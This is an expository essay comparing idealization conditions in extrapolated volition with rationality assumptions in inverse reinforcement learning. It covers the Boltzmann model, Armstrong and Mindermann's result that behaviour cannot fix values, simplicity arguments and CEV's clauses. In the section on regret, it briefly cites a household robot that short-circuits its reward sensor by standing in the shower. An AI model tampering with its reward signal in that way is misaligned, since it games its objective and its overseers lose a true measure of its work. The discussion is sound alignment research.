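# Idealization conditions in extrapolated volition and rationality assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning

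## Two ways of working out what a person values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Extrapolated volition, a notion from the philosophy of AI, is what a person would want after a given process of improvement, such as gaining more knowledge or having more time to think. Engineers already apply IRL to driving routes and robot arms, while extrapolated volition is still mainly a definition. People misjudge facts, forget things and give in to habit, so neither their actions nor their requests reliably show what they value. Both approaches have to deal with this problem if they are to help build machines that serve people well.

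### From behaviour to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known goal. A programmer specifies the situations an agent can be in, called states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action to represent what the agent values. The learning algorithm then searches for a rule, called a policy, that gives the agent's action in every state and collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less than early ones. In chess the reward function is easy to write down, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

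Most tasks have no such score. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and a related, older field in economics, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Many people can demonstrate these tasks, but hardly anyone could specify a numerical reward for them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the problem by starting with behaviour that is already optimal and looking for the reward function that it optimizes. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for training an artificial agent. However, they found that a large set of reward functions fits any one policy. The function that gives zero to everything always fits, since it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward function that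 most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives, which is sensible but only a rule of thumb.

The method has since been applied well beyond small demonstrations. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps. The function represents how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

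A program that copies the drivers can at best match their performance. With a reward function, a program can look for routes that the drivers would have liked but never found, and it may be able to do so in a city where nobody has recorded any trips. Rohin Shah's blog post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the boldest version of this aim, which is to infer from people's behaviour a utility function that captures everything that matters to them, and then let a more capable AI system pursue it further than they could alone. But to do better than people, the system needs some account of where they go wrong.

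### Why most methods assume a nearly rational agent

An observer can infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour only by assuming something about how the agent chooses. Suppose a driver takes the long road along the coast. She may like the view, or she may not know that the motorway exists. An observer who assumes that she picks the route that is best by her own values can rule out the second explanation and conclude that she values the view. In general, if the agent is optimal, the option it chooses must be worth at least as much to it as every option it rejected, so each choice narrows the set of possible reward functions.

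Strict optimality breaks on real data, though. If the driver takes the coast road on Monday and the motorway on Tuesday, in what look like the same conditions, then no reward function makes both choices optimal unless the two roads are worth exactly the same to her. So most researchers assume that the agent is noisily optimal: it usually picks the better option, and picks it more reliably the more is at stake. The standard form of this assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which *Human irrationality* (2021) describes as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. The probability of a choice *c* is proportional to the exponential of its value *V*(*c*) times a rationality coefficient β:

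$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta V(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta V(c')}}$$

The sum runs over all the options. An option's value here includes the reward the agent can expect later from taking it.

Say the coast road is worth 2 to the driver and the motorway 1. With β = 1, the probability that she takes the coast road is *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹), or about 0.73. With β = 3 it rises to about 0.95. With β = 0 it is 0.5, and as β goes to infinity it approaches 1.

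IRL runs this calculation backwards. An observer who sees the driver take the coast road on 73 days out of 100 can work out that β times the difference in value is about 1, but can't work out either factor separately. A difference of 1 with β = 1 fits the record, and so does a difference of 10 with β = 0.1, which would describe a driver who has a strong preference but acts on it very inconsistently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the coefficient cannot be identified without an already known reward function to calibrate against, and that the commonly used model sets it to 1. This does little harm for one driver and a fixed β, because the ranking of the roads comes out the same.

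There is less agreement about what the noise represents. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from an agent that satisfices, meaning that on average it gets within some margin of the best available reward. If the observer assumes nothing beyond that margin, the Boltzmann distribution follows, and a wider margin gives a lower β. On this reading, the 27 motorway days were mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) similarly treats the formula as a model of an agent's inability to optimize its true reward. Economists interpret the same formula differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the driver optimizes every day, and her choices look random only because she knows things that the observer doesn't (perhaps a friend lives off the motorway). For a single choice, the two readings predict the same frequencies,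 so the observer can't tell from counting trips whether the driver made 27 mistakes or none.

A bigger problem is that human error is often systematic rather than random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the misjudging of very high and very low probabilities as examples. The Boltzmann formula does not account for such errors. It assumes that, for any β above zero, the option an agent chooses most often is the one it values most. If a bias pushes someone towards the worse option more than half the time, an observer who trusts the formula will mistake the bias for a preference, and more data will only make the observer more certain. Rawat and Rust concede that humans are evidently not perfect optimizers, since the chess program AlphaZero beats every human player. They add that there is still relatively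 little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality.

### Fred and the diamond

Extrapolated volition starts from a person's mistake. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with Fred, who faces two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. A helper who knows that the diamond is in box B could, for example, tell Fred, open both boxes in front of him, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from the error. In Yudkowsky's view, the helper can't hand over box A and claim to have helped because Fred got what he asked for.

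Yudkowsky describes in four ways what would be wrong with giving Fred box A. The first is based on how Fred will feel, since he would be disappointed on opening box A and happier on opening box B. The second is based on how he will later judge his choice, since he would predictably wish he had chosen otherwise. The third is based on the structure of his present desire. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and chose box A only because he guessed the diamond was in it. The fourth is based on what he would do if one fact about him changed, since he would have chosen box B had he known where the diamond was. These tests agree about Fred, which makes his case easy, but they are different tests. For example, if Fred never opened his box, he would feel no disappointment, but he would still have wanted the diamond.

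Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolated volition is what a person would want after a given idealization procedure, which starts from the actual person and works out what they would value under improved conditions. In Fred's case the procedure just adds one fact. Idealized-desire accounts of value in philosophy, including well-known versions by Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis, have the same form. On these accounts, a thing is good for a person, or is a value, if the person would want or value it under suitably improved conditions. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, states Railton's test as whether a fully informed version of the person, contemplating the person's actual situation, would want their actual self to want the thing. Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional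 theories of value*, asks what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

The procedure is harder to specify for harder questions. Yudkowsky next supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what computer code Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. To answer, Fred would need more than one added fact. He would need years of education and perhaps more intelligence, and he would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Versions of Fred whose lives went slightly differently along the way would probably write different programs, and it is doubtful that today's Fred would recognize any of them. Still, today's Fred has some relevant wishes, since he would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with paperclips.

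Nobody can observe a person's volition directly, so someone has to define a procedure for computing it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that takes in knowledge about a person named Fred, possibly including a complete readout of his brain state, combines it with knowledge about the world, and outputs a description of what Fred wants. He acknowledges that calling a process "volition-extrapolating" doesn't guarantee that it finds what Fred wants, because someone could give that name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. His larger proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that a powerful AI should act on the extrapolated wishes that humanity would agree on. This requires such a procedure for everyone.

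### Values and mistakes

An IRL method would have trouble inferring what Fred values. Suppose he plays the game ten times, with the diamond always in box B, and a misleading clue sends him to box A nine times. An observer who applies the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and assumes Fred knows what the boxes hold, will conclude that he values the empty box above the diamond by about 2.2 units (the natural logarithm of 9). The arithmetic is correct, but the observer left out Fred's false belief. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the general point that repeated suboptimal actions distort any inference that assumes noisy rationality.

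Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limits. Fred's planner includes his tendency to believe the misleading clue. The observer sees only the policy and must infer both the planner and the reward function from it, which Armstrong and Mindermann prove is impossible without further assumptions. An assumption about which planner the agent uses is a rationality assumption. Given Fred's nine requests for box A, an observer who assumes that he acts well on a false belief about the boxes will conclude that he prefers the diamond, while one who assumes that he is well informed will conclude that he prefers the empty box.

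Someone who extrapolates Fred's volition also has to separate his mistakes from his values, but does so with different tools. They correct his belief about the boxes, treating it as a mistake, and keep his wish for a diamond, treating it as part of what he values. Each adjustable setting of the procedure, such as how much information to add or in what order, is an idealization condition. Together, these conditions determine what to keep of a person and what to correct. Lewis lists which conditions are ideal as one of five questions that his own definition leaves open.

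Recent work on language models brings the two methods unusually close together. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train these models, people compare pairs of answers and engineers fit a reward function to the comparisons, normally using the Boltzmann formula with one fixed β for everybody. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary instead. A language model estimates the probability that a comparison reflects a cognitive bias, and β moves closer to zero as that estimate rises. When β is zero, the formula predicts an even split whatever the person values, so the comparison provides no evidence about those values. Models trained this way, on data in which the biased answer won three times out of four, still chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment.

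Their stated aim is to learn the preferences a person would express without the bias. This is an idealization, though they don't call it that, and they reach it by adjusting a rationality coefficient. It works in their tests partly because the questions have correct answers. In one, the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. Probability theory rules that out. But Horter and colleagues also mention people's tendency to favour immediate rewards over delayed ones, and it is much less obvious how to separate preference from error there.

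The discussion beneath Shah's post explicitly translates one method into the other. A commenter suggested that an AI could first learn how a person would like their life to go while they work out their values, for example in a safe and supportive setting with time to think and people to talk to, and then learn the person's utility function only from such lives. The reply treated this idealization procedure as a "mistake model", a theory of human error in which people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they say how they want their lives to go. The commenter found the translation useful but a bit of a stretch, since he was almost certainly also mistaken about how he wanted his life to go.

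If the translation holds in general, choosing a rationality assumption and choosing idealization conditions are the same free choice. Whether they are the same remains an open question, because the two methods differ in at least two ways. IRL uses behaviour as its evidence, while Yudkowsky's procedure may draw on the whole brain. IRL also assumes that a reward function already lies behind the behaviour, while Fred the hunter-gatherer may finish his education with wishes he never had when he began it. A practical question is which theorems about reward learning, and which findings about what happens when the model of the agent is wrong, also hold for extrapolated volition.

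## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

### Planners and policies

Armstrong and Mindermann's model assumes that the observer already knows a person's complete policy and how the world responds to each of her actions. Nobody will ever know that much about a human being, but the assumption sets aside every difficulty that comes from having too little data. Because the observer can already predict everything the person does, watching her further cannot settle any remaining question about her values.

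Suppose that Mia is always either tired or rested, and always drinks either coffee or water. Her policy π is to drink coffee when tired and water when rested. A reward function *R* assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each of the four combinations of state and action. A planner *p* is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so Mia's habits, lapses of memory and false beliefs all belong to it. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if

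$$p(R) = \pi$$

Each compatible pair is a decomposition of the policy, one possible account of what she wants and how she pursues it. The model allows her only one action per state, but a state can include her whole history, so this is less restrictive than it seems.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π, so every reward function fits every policy. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, takes *p* to be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem means that Mia's habits are compatible with a love of coffee, a hatred of coffee, and indifference to both drinks.

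Banning planners that ignore their input, on the grounds that they hardly count as planners, would change little. Another planner could find the best policy for every reward function except *R*, and return π for *R*. This planner responds to its input and still makes *R* compatible with what Mia does.

If rewards can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 reward functions. A planner matches each of them with one of four possible policies, so there are 4⁸¹ planners. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce Mia's actual policy. An observer who considers all planners equally likely, whatever Mia values, therefore learns nothing about her values from her policy. To learn something, the observer has to consider some planners more likely than others, and the policy provides no grounds for that.

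The second half of Theorem 1 is that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function. Behaviour does rule out planners that can't produce it. Mia's planner can't be one that always picks coffee, because she drinks water when rested. But her behaviour rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that statements about what ought to be never follow from statements about what is without a further premise.

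### Three explanations that always fit

An observer can write down some compatible pairs for any policy without understanding anything about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate and use three of them.

The indifferent planner from the proof above, *p*<sub>π</sub>, returns π for every reward function. Pairing it with the reward function that is zero everywhere gives an account in which nothing matters to Mia and she acts by rote.

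The greedy planner, *p*<sub>g</sub>, picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. It is paired with the reward function *R*<sub>π</sub>, which gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. Under this pairing, Mia is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does.

The anti-greedy planner, −*p*<sub>g</sub>, picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. In general, −*p* given *R* picks the same actions as *p* given −*R*. The anti-greedy planner is paired with the reward function −*R*<sub>π</sub>. Under this pair, Mia dislikes everything she does and never manages to do otherwise.

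The table compares the numbers for these pairs with those for a more sensible one. In the sensible pair, Mia always prefers water, and her planner picks the better action unless she is tired, in which case a craving makes her drink coffee.

| Planner | Coffee when tired | Water when tired | Coffee when rested | Water when rested | What a machine that maximizes the reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
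| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Coffee when tired, water when rested |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Water when tired, coffee when rested |
| Best action, except for the craving | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Always water |

Each row yields the same behaviour. When Mia is tired, the greedy planner compares 1 for coffee with 0 for water and picks coffee. The anti-greedy planner compares −1 for coffee with 0 for water and also picks coffee, because it chooses the lower number. When she is rested, both pick water by the same reasoning. The last column differs in every row, and it is the one that matters for building a machine to help her.

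Economists know a construction similar to the greedy pair. Rawat and Rust point out that one can use the logarithm of each observed choice probability as the reward for that choice. The resulting model fits the data perfectly and makes the agent optimal, whatever the agent's true rewards are.

### Two milder ambiguities

Researchers knew long before 2018 that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated the known causes into what they called representational and experimental unidentifiability.

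Representational unidentifiability comes from the choice of units. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change anyone's behaviour in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless because a machine would do the same thing with either version. Amin and Singh also include the all-zero reward function in this category, since no experiment can exclude it.

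Experimental unidentifiability comes from watching the agent in too few environments. A driver who takes the coast road may like the view or may be avoiding the toll on the motorway. An experimenter can find out which by removing the toll. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely change where actions lead needs only a few environments to recover an optimal agent's reward function, up to the choice of units.

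A subtler version involves moving rewards around in time. Take any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward *r* as follows, where γ is the discount on later rewards and *P*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The formula adds a term at each step and subtracts it at the next, so over a whole journey only the term for the starting state remains. No action can change that term, so the optimal policy stays the same. A driver who enjoys arriving and a driver who enjoys each stretch of the approach can therefore behave identically. Once the roads change, the terms no longer cancel and the two drivers may behave differently. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities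 are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant.

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under three standard models of the agent: strict optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a related model that rewards the agent for varying its choices. They separately treat Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which the observer has to learn both the model and the reward function from the same data.

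Observing Mia in new environments doesn't help with that problem. We can treat her environment as part of her state, which makes her behaviour across all environments one larger policy, and Theorem 1 still applies to it. If the price of coffee triples and she still buys it when tired, an observer who thinks she loves coffee will conclude that she loves it a great deal, and one who thinks she has a craving will conclude that the craving is strong.

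### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a machine has to act for Mia without knowing her reward function. Call its policy σ, to keep it apart from hers. Its regret is the value lost, by her true reward function *R*, through not following the best policy for *R*:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\sigma}$$

Here *V* is the total reward that a policy can expect to collect, and the star marks the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound on this regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. For any policy σ,

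$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\sigma',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma',R)$$

Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. By Theorem 1, Mia's behaviour can't rule out that reward function.

Everitt and colleagues proved the bound for a machine that receives its rewards through a faulty channel. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. If the fault could take any form, the robot can't tell whether the shower is worthless and baking cakes is good, or the other way round.

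The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let *R* be the reward function with the largest gap between what the best policy earns, *M*, and what the worst policy earns, *m*. If the machine's policy earns *v* under *R*, its regret is *M* − *v*. If the true reward function is −*R* instead, the worst policy becomes the best and earns −*m*, while the machine's policy earns −*v*, so its regret is *v* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

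In Mia's case, a machine that serves her one drink in each state can get a total reward between −2 and 2, so the largest possible regret is 4 and the bound is 2. A machine that tosses a coin for each drink never has an expected regret above 2, and no method has a lower worst-case regret. A machine that copies Mia's choices has a regret of 4 if she hates what she drinks and would love the alternative.

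This is a worst-case result and does not show how likely the worst case is. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because if any fault is possible, the observed rewards have no connection with the true ones. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft for the NeurIPS machine learning conference made a similar point. The reviewer saw little new in this part, since making no assumptions about the planner has the same effect as making none about the fault, and advised them to emphasize their results about simplicity.

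### Simplicity

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. A planner that is optimal for every reward function except one looks contrived, and one might hope that contrived explanations always take longer to describe than the true one.

To test this hope, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the program has to list them.

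The measure depends on the programming language. A program in one language can begin with a translator for another, so the complexity of anything in the two languages differs by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as you like. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true account of Mia and every other account is enormously long. To exclude this, Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, one that can briefly express a few basic operations, including applying a planner to a reward function, putting a minus sign in front of both, and turning a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it. In most programming languages, even the greedy planner needs only a loop over the actions and a comparison. They call a language *c*-reasonable if converting any planner-reward pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into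 its own negative, adds at most *c* bits. They leave it to intuition how small *c* has to be.

Their Proposition 7 is that, in such a language, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest of all compatible pairs, meaning within *c* bits of the shortest. Applying the shortest pair's planner to its reward function produces π. Wrapping that computation in a planner that ignores its input, and adding the zero reward function, gives the indifferent pair, which is therefore at most *c* bits longer than the shortest pair. The same argument works for the other two degenerate pairs. If the shortest pair for a real person took ten million bits and *c* were a thousand, each degenerate pair would take at most 10,001,000 bits.

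Proposition 8 concerns the pair (−*p*, −*R*), which is compatible whenever (*p*, *R*) is, because the two minus signs cancel. Adding the signs lengthens the description only slightly, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most *c*. If (*p*, *R*) describes a woman who likes coffee and is good at getting what she likes, then (−*p*, −*R*) describes one who dislikes coffee and just as reliably fails to avoid it. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong calls this kind of reversed skill acting "nega-competently".

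People have proposed several repairs. One counts a program's running time as well as its length. This seems to penalize the greedy pair, whose planner has to consult π once for every action, but not the indifferent pair, which takes hardly longer to run than π itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two pairs also avoid this penalty if planners may read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't help either, since zero is the simplest possible reward function and the greedy planner is about as simple as planners get. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then divide the complexity in any proportion by splitting the states into two groups and using the indifferent pair for one and the greedy pair for the other.

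In a note introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah compares a preference for simplicity with regularization, the machine learning practice of penalizing complicated models. He finds the proof suggestive, but adds that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to regularization in general.

### The unproved step

Propositions 7 and 8 are proved, and the only judgement they rely on is which languages are reasonable. They show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but leave open where the sensible pair lies. By a sensible pair, Armstrong and Mindermann mean one that matches human judgements about what the person wants and where she goes wrong. The propositions therefore don't show that choosing the simplest explanation would fail, and it might still work if the sensible pair is also at or close to the minimum.

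They therefore need a further claim, Conjecture 9, that the complexity of a sensible pair is not close to the minimum. They don't prove it, and they describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. They also can't state it precisely, because a formal definition of a sensible pair would probably already solve the problem.

They first argue that human error is complicated. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every such bias in every situation. These numbers are trivial for the degenerate pairs, since Mia's own regret is always zero for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and she loses 1 at every step for the anti-greedy one.

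They also argue that much of this information is absent from the policy. People disagree about which choices are irrational, so any particular sensible pair reflects the judgement of whoever drew it up. Armstrong later rested the case on this point alone in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, arguing that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her full policy, so some of it has to come from elsewhere. Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values, and nobody has found one.

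The conference reviewer thought this claim was the weak part of the draft. Armstrong and Mindermann had written it as a formal assumption, an inequality in which the extra complexity had to exceed five times a constant. The reviewer objected that they hadn't justified the assumption, that the constant could be large, and that the number of pairs they counted as "simplest" grew exponentially with the constant. The reviewer found the reasoning in their reply convincing and raised the score. The final version states the claim as a conjecture.

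Pairs of "comparable complexity" can have very different probabilities. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, (−*p*, −*R*) starts out about a thousand times less likely than (*p*, *R*). But Proposition 8 only limits the size of the difference in complexity, and either pair could be the shorter one. An observer would need some reason to think that the true pair is the one without the minus signs.

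### An objection from physics

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the argument proves too much. Physicists try to explain the whole sequence of events in the universe, *E*, by initial conditions *C* and laws *L* such that *L*(*C*) = *E*. This equation has the same form as *p*(*R*) = π, and it has degenerate solutions too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that *E* then happens. Or the initial conditions could be *E* itself, with laws that do nothing. Both solutions have descriptions only slightly longer than the shortest description of *E*.

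The arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply to the laws of nature. The true laws are complicated. Together with the initial conditions, they contain information that *E* lacks about what would have happened if things had started differently. Physicists have also been searching for them for centuries without finishing. If these points showed that simplicity can't identify a person's values, they would also show that it can't identify the laws of nature, and few philosophers of science would accept that conclusion for these reasons.

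Kokotajlo then notes that the proofs don't rule out the sensible pair itself being the shortest way to generate the policy. Suppose the shortest program for Mia's policy stores what she really values and runs her real planner on it. Any program for the indifferent pair must contain some description of π, and the shortest one available is *p*(*R*). So the indifferent pair is slightly longer than the sensible pair, as are the other two. Proposition 7 is still true, since the difference is within *c* bits, but an observer who always picks the simplest pair will pick the right one.

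If so, what matters is whether anything else is simpler than the sensible pair, not how complex the sensible pair is. A pair that contains more information than the policy also isn't necessarily longer. For example, a short program that prints a long table may reveal how someone generated the table, which the table alone doesn't, but the program is still the shortest way to specify the table.

Armstrong replied by pointing to Mia's biases. The sensible pair of planner and reward function determines how far she falls short of her own values in nearly every state, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both her policy and a table of these shortfalls. Unless some short calculation derives the table from the policy, the sensible pair is much longer than the policy. Nobody has found such a calculation, which he took as evidence that none exists. Kokotajlo objected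 that this assumes what is in dispute. If the shortest program for the policy already runs her planner on her reward function, it needs almost no extra code to output the shortfalls too.

Kokotajlo is right that nothing Armstrong and Mindermann prove rules out his hypothesis, and their informal arguments bear on it only weakly. But the hypothesis is demanding because it requires the most compact description of everything a person would ever do to keep her values in one part and her errors in another. Evolution had no obvious reason to build brains that way. Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity isn't enough to separate values from errors, partly because better theories of the brain will probably describe many components, and people will then have to argue about which of them a machine should respect and which it should improve on.

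Armstrong gives a different answer in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, based on the consequences of choosing wrongly. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations describe. No evidence could favour one theory over the other. Most people would reject the angels because they make the theory more complicated, but an engineer who believed in them would make the same predictions and build the same satellites.

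Rival reward functions are not interchangeable, even when they predict the same behaviour. The pairs in Mia's table make identical predictions, but a machine would serve her different drinks depending on which pair it used. In the discussion beneath *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a commenter gives a more troubling case. An AI might conclude that people don't really want coffee and drink it because of some limitation. It might equally conclude that people really want heroin, since those who try it act as if they want more, and that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it. Both conclusions can fit everything that people do. The discussion also includes one case where the choice between the two physical theories could matter, since someone who cares about angels might act differently depending on which theory they believed.

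This answer also shows a difference from physics. The theory that there is only an empty void and a law that *E* happens agrees with ordinary physics about actual events, but not about what would happen in an experiment nobody has run, so physicists can often separate such rivals by running one. A complete policy already includes what Mia would do in every situation, so no such experiments are left. That makes a mistake about values harder to detect and more serious than a mistake about angels. Whether a preference for simplicity would lead to the mistake still depends on Conjecture 9.

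### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation cannot supply. One such assumption is that Mia drinks coffee out of a craving, and another is that she drinks it because she likes it. The Boltzmann formula is also a normative assumption when an observer uses it to decide what someone values. People constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since Theorem 1 applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. In an appendix, they use two poker programs to look for further evidence inside the agent.

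Armstrong's informal version has a simpler agent, whose complete algorithm is known. It keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses another button, X, then switches to a third, and switches back if the outsider presses X again. This same algorithm is compatible with three accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press the first button, with X working like coercive brain surgery. It may always have wanted to press the other, with X freeing it from an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which of the two it enjoys pressing.

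In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong concludes that an agent's preferences are an interpretation someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can treat a thing as a rational agent in order to predict it. People instinctively interpret one another in similar ways, so these interpretations seem natural. Armstrong's conclusion goes further than the theorems. They show only that a policy doesn't determine a reward function, so there could still be a fact about Mia's values that her policy doesn't reveal.

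It is also unclear how much an observer has to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that it might be enough to tell an AI that already understands human concepts to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, the answer was that it would not, but would probably come closer than other approaches.

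A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that obvious constraints would help a lot. That morning he had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that we can reject any reward function that ranks the stabbing above the sandwich. He proposed collecting many such examples and scoring each pair of planner and reward function by how well the pair predicts what people do, how highly the reward function alone rates what they do, and how simple both parts are.

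Armstrong agreed that this would eliminate many reward functions, including the degenerate ones, but he did not agree that the remaining ones would be safe. Excluding the anti-rational account of a person takes very little information. There are countless other wrong accounts, many of them simpler than the right one, and he thought that anyone who wrote enough constraints to exclude them all would have written out the right reward function by hand. The commenter replied that a single constraint, checked against many examples, can rule out large groups of reward functions at once.

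Another participant worried that the constraints themselves might be wrong, even one as seemingly safe as the assumption that people are at least better than chance at getting what they want. If human actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, for reasons that nobody yet understands, an AI that makes this assumption would have to conclude that people want a terrible future.

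## What idealization conditions settle and what they leave open

We can write an idealization procedure as a function *E*. It takes in a complete description of a person, *x*, and a list of settings, θ, and returns *v*, what the person would value:

$$E(x,\theta) = v$$

A brain scan might one day supply *x*, but someone has to choose the idealization conditions in θ. The example of Fred and the two boxes has only one. CEV has many more, and its definition only suggests them. Yudkowsky defines it, in terms he admits are poetic, as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together".

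### The clauses of CEV as settings

The first clause, "knew more", corrects a person's false beliefs and fills in what they don't know. Yudkowsky's ideal, which the AI would approximate, was to insert new knowledge into the person's mind, have them sit and think for a year, and look at their opinions after fifty years of growing up. A programmer would still have to choose the knowledge, the order in which it arrives, and whether the person reads about a thing or lives through it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, would have the person know everything the AI knows, but says that even the phrase "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

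Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, treat the choice of information as a pricing problem. In their mechanism, a language model acts as the buyer, inspects information before paying for it, and can then forget what it saw. They analyse whether this leads sellers to price information at its true value. But the value of information depends on the buyer's goals, so such a market suits someone with settled goals better than someone whose goals the information might change.

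The second clause, "thought faster", gives the person more time. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. He also lets the clause cover thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons. A programmer would have to decide how much time and capacity to add. The extra week improves the plan without changing the goal. Fifty years and a much larger brain might leave the person with no interest in bananas, and the clause does not define when better thinking about old goals becomes acquiring new ones.

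The third clause concerns people's wishes about themselves. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, that he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, and that this hope would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

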